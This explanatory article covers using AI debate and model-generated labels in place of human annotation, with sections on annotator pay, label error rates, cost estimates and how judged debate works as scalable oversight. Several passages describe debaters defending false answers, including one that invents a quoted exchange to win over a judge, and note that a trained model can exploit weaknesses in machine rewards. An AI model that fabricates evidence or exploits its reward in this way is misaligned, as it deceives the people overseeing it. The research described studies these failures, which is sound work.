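# Using AI debate and model-generated labels in place of human annotation

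## What human labels, machine labels and AI debate are

Labelling by AI debate produces data for machine learning. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, argue over the right answer to a question, and a project then records the outcome as correct. This would replace the usual method, in which people read items one at a time and write down an answer for each. Researchers developed debate between models mainly to supervise strong systems and to improve models' answers, and its use for producing labels in bulk grew out of that work.

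### Labels and ground truth

A label is the answer attached to an item of data, such as "toxic" for a comment, "relevant" for a search result, or "answer B is better" for a pair of replies. In one example, the labeler has to choose which of two one-line summaries is more faithful to a CNN interview that touches on General Motors. In the first summary the company lost $10.6 billion in 2005, and in the second it lost $10 billion. The interview gives the figure as $10.6 billion, so the label should be "the first summary". This example comes from *Improve factual consistency with LLM Debates*, which Shayan Ray, an applied scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), published on the company's machine learning blog in November 2024.

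Ground truth means the labels that a project treats as correct, whoever or whatever produced them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that the true value behind a label may be unknown or contested, so projects work with stand-ins. "Gold labels" often come from experts. "Silver labels" come from combining several annotators' answers, such as by keeping the most common one. Either kind can be wrong on a given item and still serve as ground truth.

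Projects use labels to train models and to measure them. In training, the General Motors item shows a model what to reproduce, and a wrong label teaches it that dropping $600 million from a loss is acceptable. In measurement, the label is part of an answer key, and a wrong label marks a model's correct answer as a mistake. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, places and organisations. When 6% of the key is wrong, a test can hardly rank two models that both score around 94%.

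### How people produce labels

A human annotation project starts with a scheme, which lists the permitted labels, and guidelines, which explain when each applies. A small team tests both in a pilot, finds cases the guidelines do not cover, and revises. Annotators then label the data in batches, ideally with at least two people on each item. After each batch, managers check the quality and, if it is too low, retrain annotators or rewrite the guidelines. The last step is adjudication, which turns several people's answers into one final label.

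*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov et al., 2024), the collection from which Ray later took the interviews, used this approach. Professional linguistic annotators judged whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the source, meaning that the source stated or implied it. They had a practice session, then several pilot rounds in which two people did every task and each received individual feedback. Each annotation covered one topic in a conversation of roughly 800 to 1,200 words, with the handful of summaries written about that topic, and took 36 minutes on average.

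Even so, the annotators often disagreed. Tang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If both annotators call a fifth of all sentences inconsistent, they would agree on 68% of sentences by chance, so a raw agreement of 81% gives a kappa of about 0.41. The kappas in *TofuEval* were 0.42 for broadcast interviews and 0.34 for council meetings. Most of the disputes arose because annotators marked sentences as inconsistent for the wrong reason, such as a summary leaving something out. The research team therefore reviewed the written explanations and removed the false alarms.

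Few projects adjudicate that carefully, or at least few report it. Among the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues examined where adjudication applied, 34% kept the most common answer, 14% had a skilled annotator settle each item, and 46% did not clearly state their method. Hardly any used the more refined methods, which weight each annotator's answers by estimated reliability.

Expert work of this kind is expensive. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recorded how research papers describe their own annotation. Two people labelled each annotation task independently, discussed their differences, and called in a third person when they could not agree. Labelling 72 tasks, with up to 26 entries each, took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 a task.

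The money mostly buys consistency. Harvey and colleagues stress that agreement between annotators shows that the process is repeatable, not that the labels are right. Two annotators who both think rounding is harmless will agree on the wrong General Motors summary. Careful annotators may also disagree if the guidelines don't say how to treat rounding. Harvey and colleagues call this ambiguity and distinguish it from error, where an annotator fails to follow clear instructions. Training or replacing annotators can reduce error, but reducing ambiguity requires better guidelines.

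### Three ways to get a label from a model

A machine label is a label that a model produces, with or without debate. In the simplest method, the project gives one model the guidelines, the interview and the two summaries, and records its reply. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this on a large scale once their hand-labelled set was ready. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 2,667 further annotation tasks from 1,603 papers for €8,300, about €3 a task. The saving over human labelling explains much of the interest in machine labels. A known weakness is that minor changes to a prompt can shift the labels, a 2023 finding cited in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026).

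A majority vote makes the label depend less on any single reply. The project asks several models, or the same model several times, and keeps the most common answer. The models must answer without seeing the other replies. If five models read the General Motors interview separately and four choose the first summary, the label is "the first summary".

In a debate, the models see one another's arguments, and the outcome is called a debate label. The term "debate" refers to two different procedures.

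In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a neutral judge picks one. On the General Motors item, one debater defends the summary with $10.6 billion and the other defends the summary with $10 billion, regardless of which summary either model would have chosen itself. In Ray's version, both debaters argue from the interview for three rounds. The judge has not read the interview and sees only the question, the two summaries and the arguments, with instructions to trust only quotations that match the interview word for word. Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 for cases in which the judge knows less than the debaters. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that the judge can be a person or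 a weaker model; the experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used models. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not have found the answer alone tell which case holds up under attack, but it does not always work. In Ray's sample transcript for the General Motors item, the judge noted that one debater had the exact figure, then chose the summary with the rounded one.

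In a consensus debate, several models answer, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, usually over a few rounds. The label is the answer they agree on or the one most of them give at the end. No model has to defend an assigned side, and a judge is optional. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024) is the best-known description of the method, with several copies of a language model working towards a common final answer. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* gives a plain-language account in which the process ends with a vote. For example, after three models read the General Motors interview, two might choose the first summary and the third might choose the second because people often round large figures. The third model then reads the others' replies, finds the $10.6 billion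 quotation in both, and may switch. Because the models have influenced one another before the final vote, three matching answers are not three separate opinions.

Both procedures are called "multi-agent debate", which can cause confusion. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. In one early definition the models work towards a common answer, in another they need not reach one, and in a third a judge runs the debate and produces the solution. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates the two procedures by purpose. Judged debate helps a judge assess answers that the judge might be unable to produce or verify alone, while consensus debate is meant to improve the group's own answer.

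Evidence that one kind of debate works is therefore not evidence that the other does. A judged debate succeeds if the judge decides better with the arguments than without them, even if neither debater learns anything, while a consensus debate succeeds if the final answer is better than the same models' majority vote without discussion. Judged debate typically fails when a persuasive argument convinces the judge of the wrong answer, and consensus debate when a model gives up the right answer to agree with the others. Debaters before a judge disagree because they were told to, so their disagreement is little evidence of how hard the item is. If models that were free to agree still disagree after several rounds, that is at least a plausible reason for escalation, which means passing the item to a person.

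### Where labels enter the training of a model

Developers train a large language model in stages, and labels do a different job in each.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in documents, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything for this task. Labels matter in choosing the documents. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which a language model rates texts for qualities such as educational value. A small classifier that needs little computing power learns to imitate the ratings and then filters the full collection.

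Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of worked examples, commonly an instruction paired with the response the model should give. Here the label is the output the model learns to produce. For the General Motors item, the example would contain the interview, the two summaries and the correct choice. The model that learns from these labels is called the student.

Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people want from it, such as honest and helpful replies. The labels used in this training are often comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark which of two replies is better, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the main model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges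 Reward Stronger Models*, note that human labels are expensive and typically gathered ahead of time, so they can become outdated as the model changes during training. Machine labels are faster to obtain but uneven in quality, and a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues also argue that rewarding a bad answer does more damage than failing to reward a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a missed reward only withholds encouragement.

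### The proposal to use debate as ground truth

In the AWS post, Ray argues that a project can start with human annotation, but that this is expensive, slow and hard to scale, and the annotators may not reach consensus. Debates between models could instead supply ground truth for raw, unlabelled data, and developers could use it "to build and pre-train larger and more powerful LLMs" (large language models).

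Ray's complaint about cost and speed seems fair, given that each annotation in *TofuEval* took 36 minutes. The point about consensus is weaker. Ray means debate with a judge, and a judge who must name a winner will give every item one label, even when careful people disagree about it. If the guidelines never said whether rounding counts as an error, the judge's verdict gives the General Motors item a label but doesn't fix the gap in the guidelines. Ray also mentions pre-training, but a debate answers a particular question, and pre-training has little use for such answers except in choosing documents. Debate labels fit more naturally in fine-tuning, which Ray mentions as well, and in alignment training.

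In the post's conclusion, Ray says that a project should compare debate with human annotation on a varied subset of data from its own field before using debate on a large scale. The post's demonstration does not make this comparison. It covers ten interviews, uses models from 2024 or earlier, and measures "accuracy" by how often the judge repeats a choice when the summaries swap places, whether or not the choice is right.

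Even with the far stronger models of 2026, anyone considering the proposal has to ask whether the items have a right answer that someone could establish, or whether the label is meant to record what people think. If there is a right answer, does debate find it more often than one strong model does, or than a majority vote for the same money? Can the project tell which items the models failed to settle, and do people do any better on those? How do the labels compare with a trusted sample, a small random set of items whose labels people have established with special care? Are the remaining mistakes scattered or all of one kind, as they would be if every model on the panel accepted $10 billion as close enough to $10.6 billion? A student model may learn such an error from its labels, and the error could fade or grow if the student then labels the data for the next model.

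## Deciding whether human labels can be replaced

People who want to replace human labels usually complain that they are too expensive, too slow to collect and unreliable. How far the first two complaints hold depends on whom a project would otherwise hire. Pay and jobs in simple labelling are declining, partly because of automation, while AI companies spend heavily on experts' time.

### What annotators earn

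For 21 years, Amazon Mechanical Turk was a standard source of cheap human labels. Projects posted small tasks that strangers did online for a few cents each (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*). Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026. The company gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), although AI had begun to do some of the simple work the marketplace once needed people for.

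Some labellers elsewhere still earn very little. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP, describes a labeller in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Generalists on hourly pay have also faced lower rates and dismissals. Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to produce training data, had about 5,000 people on a labelling project for Meta at its peak. In late 2025 it offered workers from that project very similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. In September 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, dismissed around 500 annotators, a third of the team. It told them in an email, quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), that it wanted more specialists and no longer needed most generalists.

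*AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (2026), a 交汇点新闻 report from the Chinese province of Jiangsu, describes how annotators used to spend five minutes drawing boxes on one image and now spend one minute correcting the boxes that software draws. The head of a data company in Xuzhou estimates that automatic labelling can replace about 85% of manual work in mature fields such as assisted driving and factory inspection. Basic annotators earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, while the best-paid specialists earn up to 50,000.

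Expert work has grown. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of the previous year. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). It listed an average contracted rate of $90 an hour in late November 2026, slightly below the average of more than $95 it advertised in July.

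Pay varies widely around these averages. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* reports a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in early December 2026, with most offers between $35 and $150. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 on one platform and $24 on another. Advertised rates can also differ from what workers receive. Even "generalist" jobs can now require qualifications. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour, and the company asks for either graduate study or a degree with two to three years of experience.

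### What 50,000 labels would cost

Suppose a project needs expert labels for 50,000 items and has three experts label each item separately. Each expert labels 20 items an hour and earns $95 an hour, the rate in Mercor's *Consulting Expert* listing.

Cost per item = ($95 / 20) × 3 = $14.25

Total cost = $14.25 × 50,000 = $712,500

Speed is the least certain of these assumptions. Twenty items an hour allows three minutes for each, which might be enough for a short question and answer. The linguists who labelled the *TofuEval* interviews needed 36 minutes per annotation. At that pace, the same calculation gives a cost of $171 an item, or $8.55 million in total. With generalists at $16 an hour and three minutes an item, the total drops to $120,000.

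The $712,500 also covers only the annotators' pay, and a supplier adds its own fee. Mercor kept roughly 30% of what the client paid on its first contract, when it was still placing software developers, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, the client's bill would be just over $1 million.

The job takes 7,500 hours of expert work. Mercor's listing for generalists is for 10 to 20 hours a week, so fifty people working 15 hours a week would need ten weeks, plus time to settle the items they disagree on.

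*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human annotators. Labelling the 640 short items in its test set with one prompt to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50, or 0.7 cents a label. The gap is smaller for longer items. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues extracted annotation tasks from whole research papers, the model cost about a thirtieth as much as people did. A debate costs more than a single label because several models write several rounds of argument. Even at a hundred times the cost of one GPT-4 label, though, a debate would cost 70 cents an item, compared with $14.25 for the three experts.

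The complaints that human annotation is slow and expensive are therefore justified, at least when experts do the labelling. Any reason to keep human labels must be based on the information they contain.

### How often human labels are wrong

Nahum and colleagues found error rates similar to those Klie and colleagues collected, and also showed how models can help find such errors and where that method can mislead.

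They took four datasets in which the label records whether a text agrees with its source. The texts were summaries of news articles (a dataset called MNBM), chatbot replies (BEGIN), claims about Wikipedia passages (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS). From each they drew 160 items at random. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model of the same period, then judged every item under four differently worded prompts, which gave eight probabilities that the text was consistent with its source. The researchers averaged them:

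p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈) / 8

The models' label was "consistent" if p̄ was above 0.5 and "inconsistent" otherwise. Their confidence was the probability of the label they chose, so a p̄ of 0.04 meant "inconsistent" with 96% confidence.

The models often disagreed with the existing labels, and either could have been wrong, so two of the researchers relabelled the disputed items. They worked separately, in shuffled order, without seeing the old labels or the models' answers. They then discussed the items they had labelled differently, and their agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%.

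| Dataset | Items where the models disagreed with the label | Items where the label was wrong | Share of disputes the models won |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (claims) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two. One of the disputes that the models won concerned a news article about a 15-year-old who drove a tractor as a taxi for drunk friends. The summary described the boy as "driving a taxi on a night taxi", and the original annotators had labeled it consistent.

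MNBM and BEGIN have the highest error rates of the four datasets, even though their labels were made with care. For both, three annotators trained through two pilot studies and reached a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.7. As Harvey and colleagues warn, agreement shows consistency, not correctness.

But the experts sided with the models in only about 46% of disputes overall, so accepting the models' answer every time would have introduced slightly more errors than it removed. The share rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% sure that a label was wrong. With models of that generation, a confident disagreement was a good reason to recheck an item, but not to change its label without review.

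After the labels were corrected, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and PaLM 2's from 0.71 to 0.81, because many of their supposed mistakes had been errors in the original labels. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 0.76 to 0.73. It also dropped from second to eighth in a ranking of nine models by how well they separated consistent from inconsistent texts. DeBERTa-v3 had apparently learned the annotators' habit of marking too many texts as inconsistent, which raised its score when the test labels contained the same errors. Among the items whose labels turned out to be wrong, 58% were really consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% of them consistent.

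Nobody re-examined the items on which the models and the old label agreed, which affects all of these numbers. Any mistake they shared stayed in the corrected key as the right answer, so the error rates are minimums for the sample. The models' improved scores may also be too high, because the procedure could change a label only when the models disagreed with it.

Nahum and colleagues also hired workers on Mechanical Turk, with only basic entry requirements, to label 400 of the items three times each. They rejected 1,163 submissions before they had 1,200 acceptable ones, often because the explanation was missing or simply copied the text. Among the accepted labels, agreement between workers was 0.07, barely above chance. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the old and the corrected labels. Results improve when workers are selected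 more carefully. For SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, crowd workers needed 10,000 previously approved tasks to take part, and their agreement was 0.50, against 0.58 for experts. Where the models and these better workers differed by more than a point on a five-point scale, the experts' ratings still tended to be closer to the models'.

Early claims that models had overtaken human annotators depend on which humans the models were compared with. In a well-known 2023 study, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better than crowd workers, who often work quickly for a few cents a task. That result mattered to anyone buying crowd-sourced labels, but it did not show that a model could replace trained annotators. In Nahum and colleagues' four datasets, trained annotators and models were about equally accurate, at roughly 87% and 85% when measured against the corrected labels.

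### Annotators who use AI themselves

A project that pays for human labels may get machine labels anyway. The Next Web mentions a 2023 study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their tasks. To discourage this, Nahum and colleagues disabled copying and right-clicking on their labelling page.

Better pay has not stopped annotators from using AI to do their work. In September 2026, the 404 Media investigation *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies working for OpenAI had fired several contractors for doing so. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and are constantly fired for it. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts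 forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors used AI to rate AI output.

These accounts don't show how common AI use is among contractors, because Cox spoke to only four, all anonymous, and a company can count only the people it catches. Catching them is hard. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They should instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion. Contractors can also spoil labels without using AI. Cox's fourth source, who had trained models for various companies, described choosing answers at random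 or deliberately picking the worst one.

Labels that annotators secretly get from a chatbot are worse for a project than labels it openly generates with a model. The project pays human rates without knowing which model or prompt produced the labels, so it can't repeat or correct the process. Secret machine labels also spoil comparisons, because a high match between "human" and machine labels may show only that two chatbots agree. Anyone who plans to test debate labels against human ones should first find out how the human labels were produced.

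### Mistakes and real disagreement

Ray's other complaint was that annotators may not reach consensus. Whether that is a defect depends on what the label is for.

The General Motors interview either gives a loss of $10.6 billion or it doesn't. For an item like this an annotator is a witness to something outside anyone's opinion, and a fallible witness. More witnesses help. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

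0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A more accurate labeler can replace a less accurate one, and a label's correctness does not depend on whether a person assigned it.

Labels for preferences and values are different because they are meant to record people's own judgments. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. According to their instruction guide, the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", but no document settles how much warmth is appropriate. If 70 out of 100 users prefer the warmer of two replies, the other 30 are not mistaken, and a label that reads "the warmer reply is better" discards their opinion. A model may predict the 70–30 split well, but the only way to confirm its prediction is to ask people.

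Human ratings can miss this target as well. The Project Lily contractors follow a company's guide, so their ratings partly reflect OpenAI's idea of warmth. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site about people who train AI, describes another contractor who had to judge the tone of a chatbot's replies to users who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Those users may have judged the tone differently. Replacing such a rater with a model is a much smaller loss than it sounds, because the rater was also only predicting the users' preferences.

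A project can often tell mistakes from real disagreement by having the annotators compare their reasons. When the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study did so, 69% of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one of them had spotted a contradiction that the other had overlooked. Mistakes normally come to light this way, when one person points to a sentence and the other sees the problem. If two people have read the same text and guidelines, understand each other's reasons and still differ, more discussion will probably not uncover a right answer. The test isn't perfect, since people also give way to confident colleagues, so it helps to record what changed each person's mind.

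Much paid annotation now falls between these two cases. Whether a financial analysis is sound is more than a matter of taste, yet nobody can look the answer up. The 凤凰网 feature explains that models could learn to write software by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs. Few other kinds of work give such clear feedback. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for judging work. The professions vary widely, and Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* mentions poets who earn $150 an hour from Mercor. With a rubric, the expert decides once what matters, and a model can then apply that decision to thousands of items.

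### Keeping people or replacing them

The best evidence for keeping human annotators is that the companies that seem to need them least still use them. OpenAI could have its own models, which are among the strongest in the world, rate ChatGPT's replies for very little money, but it still pays people to do it. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, and they are unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on answers their own systems could supply. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Fortune that people can teach models the "judgment, nuance, and taste" that only people know. He has a financial interest in that claim, so his customers' spending is stronger evidence.

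In some fields, results on expert tasks are also a reason not to assume that models would label well. Benchmarks Mercor published in November 2026 include 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, on which the best model listed scored 27.4%, and a set of accounting tasks, on which the best scored 71.5%. The low legal score does not prove that models would label legal memos badly, because checking a memo is easier than writing one.

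The labs are buying rubrics, preferences and difficult professional work, so their spending is not evidence that they need people to check whether a summary matches an interview. The layoffs at xAI and the pay cut on the Meta project suggest that demand for ordinary labelling has weakened.

The case for replacing human labels depends on the quality of the human labels a project can realistically get. Hardly any project can afford three attentive experts for every item. It may only be able to afford one tired generalist, or a contractor who consults a chatbot. Careful annotators got up to a fifth of the labels wrong in Nahum and colleagues' datasets. Models from 2023 were already about as accurate, and models from 2026 are much stronger. With machine labels, a project also has a record of the model and the prompt, so if it finds a fault, it can fix the prompt and label everything again by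 the next day. A project that saves most of $712,500 can spend part of it on human work where it matters most, such as having experts slowly label and discuss a few hundred items.

For questions of fact, the case for replacing human labels is the stronger one, provided that the project first checks that the models are right more often than the available annotators on its own kind of item. However, models may share a blind spot, and a large set of their labels would then repeat the same error thousands of times. Questions of value still need human labels however strong the models become, because better reasoning does not tell a model what a particular group of people wants. Expert judgment falls in between and will probably shift towards models one field at a time.

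The first row of the table below is for items that an automatic checker can label without people or debate. For code, the checker is a set of tests. For mathematics, it can be Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

| What the label records | Example | Who or what should supply it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that a program can check | Does this code do its job? Is this proof valid? | The tests or Lean. An argument between models adds nothing to a check that has already passed or failed. | Make sure that the tests cover the intended behaviour, or that the formal statement means what the original question meant |
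| A fact with a source | Does this summary match the interview? | Models, if they do at least as well on a trusted sample as the annotators the project could afford | Label the trusted sample with care and settle the items that the models cannot |
| Expert judgment | Is this legal memo sound? | Experts write the rubric, and models apply it in fields where their verdicts match those of experts | Revise the rubric and judge the cases it does not foresee |
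| A value or preference | Which of these two replies is better in tone? | People from the group whose views matter, with the spread of their answers kept. Models can estimate the answers for further items. | Keep answering fresh samples, to show whether the estimates still hold |

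## Producing labels with two debaters and a judge

Judged debate works best on items that have a right answer and a source. The researchers who tested it were studying supervision, so they usually kept their judges weak or uninformed on purpose. A project that only needs good labels has no reason to limit its judges this way, and some of its choices should differ from theirs.

### How to run a debate

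*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. Two copies of a model debate a question about a short science-fiction story that the judge has not read.

The project first needs two candidate answers. A scheme with two labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", already supplies them. For open questions, somebody has to choose them. Khan and colleagues paired the correct answer from a reading test with the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting, because a debater defending an implausible answer often concedes. A project without an answer key could use a model's two most common answers. Elasky and colleagues start from a single answer instead. One model, the proposer, gives and defends the answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels it right or wrong. This suits a project that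 already has labels and wants to check them.

The project then gives each debater an answer to defend. Random assignment ensures that both answers get a defence, but one debater has to argue for something false. The alternative is to let one debater choose an answer and make the other oppose it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared this alternative with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. Judges noticed wrong choices far more often in a debate than in a consultancy, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Both debaters should get the same prompt. A project without labels doesn't know which side is wrong anyway, and Khan and colleagues warn that models are more likely to give up if the prompt reveals that their answer is false.

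Debates usually have three rounds, so that each debater can state a case, attack the opponent's and defend its own. The debaters can write at the same time, so that neither has the last word, or take turns, so that each can answer the other's latest argument. *On scalable oversight* found no significant difference between these two formats, or between one round and three. In Khan and colleagues' tests, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weak judges got worse after that. One or two rounds are probably enough for labelling in bulk. Khan and colleagues also rejected any argument of more than 150 words, because model judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse.

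A program checks every quotation by searching the source for exactly the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The words must match exactly because a looser check could accept a quotation that drops a word like "not" and reverses the meaning. The quotations matter more than the arguments around them. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell without the quotations, and that the quotations alone produced higher accuracy than the full debate. They kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read, so a project with a model as judge could leave them out.

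The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer, ideally with a confidence score. Model judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so Khan and colleagues had the judge decide every debate twice, with the answers swapped. This doubles the amount of judging, and *On scalable oversight* found that judging once with the answers in random order gives the same average accuracy. For labels, though, the second verdict is useful because if the judge picks a different answer after the swap, that particular label is unreliable. Repeated verdicts can also be combined by majority vote. Using three votes raised a GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy by about four percentage points.

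Finally, the project stores the transcript with the label, along with the models, prompts, answer order and confidence. The extra records take little space, and without them nobody could later find out why a label was wrong. Some projects also use the transcripts to train student models.

### A debate that ended with the wrong label

Khan and colleagues print one debate about a story in which two visitors from other planets meet in Tangier. The question is what one of them, Paul, is doing there. The right answer is looking for a source of protein, and the wrong one is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth. Paul says he is doing research for a "meat trust" and asks the narrator the same question. The narrator replies that he is scouting for tourists.

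In the first round, Debater A quoted Paul's line about the meat trust. Debater B quoted the narrator's line about tourists and claimed that Paul had said it. Both quotations passed the check because both are in the story. In the second round, Debater A correctly objected that the narrator had said the line about tourists, but repeated the meat-trust quotation as its only evidence. Debater B replied that the meat research was a side detail. In the third round, Debater A repeated the same quotation, and Debater B invented an exchange in which Paul answers the narrator's question with the line about tourists.

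The human judge could not tell who had said what and chose Debater B with 55% confidence, the lowest the scale allowed for a chosen answer. The judge explained that Debater B's words were already highlighted as a verified quotation. The check showed only that the words were in the story, but the judge took it as support for a false claim about who said them.

Debater A could have won by quoting the narrator's question and the start of Paul's reply, which together take 16 words. Anyone with the full page would have seen who was speaking in Tangier. Another printed debate was about whether a boy had taught his friend about isotopes on a hike. There, the correct debater did find the decisive line, a quotation from the friend's mother that placed the lesson at dinner afterwards. The correct debater's poor choice of evidence contributed to the error in 67% of the debates that human judges got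 wrong.

### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to defend

The case for debate rests on the claim in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer has to overcome every objection the opponent might raise, so the opponent needs only one that works. For example, a debater defending the rounded General Motors figure has to explain away the exact figure in the interview, while the opponent only has to quote it.

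"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, not every argument about both places. If both debaters are good, each picks the strongest reply available, so the line the judge hears is evidence about all the others.

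They put this in mathematical terms. Let H be the judge, who returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob on question q, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, if there is a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, a judge who can make only quick checks can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers problems that need little memory but may need an enormous amount of time. This holds only if both sides argue perfectly.

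For example, suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes up to a million. Bob asks how many of them are in the lower half. Because the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge can then catch the false total by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

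Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate version, an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest player had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with that rule and 74.4% without it, which is a good reason to fix both candidate answers before a debate begins.

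The argument can fail in several ways. The judge may hold a false belief that no reply can change, or may fail to recognize the decisive reply, as in Amazon's demonstration. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. A debate that follows one line of argument may miss a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence, such as a pattern of harassment across fifty mild comments. Debate also needs facts that somebody can show to the judge, so it cannot usefully address how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

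The original theory also required too much computation from the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that it assumed this debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new forms of debate in which a polynomial number is enough, so the honest debater needs far less computation as problems grow.

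Irving and colleagues expected debaters to learn to be honest through training, after losing many games by lying. They also let both debaters defend the same answer, so neither had to lie. A labelling project that prompts ordinary models and assigns them opposite sides gets neither benefit, so it has to rely on the judge to spot the lie.

### Experiments with people and models from before 2025

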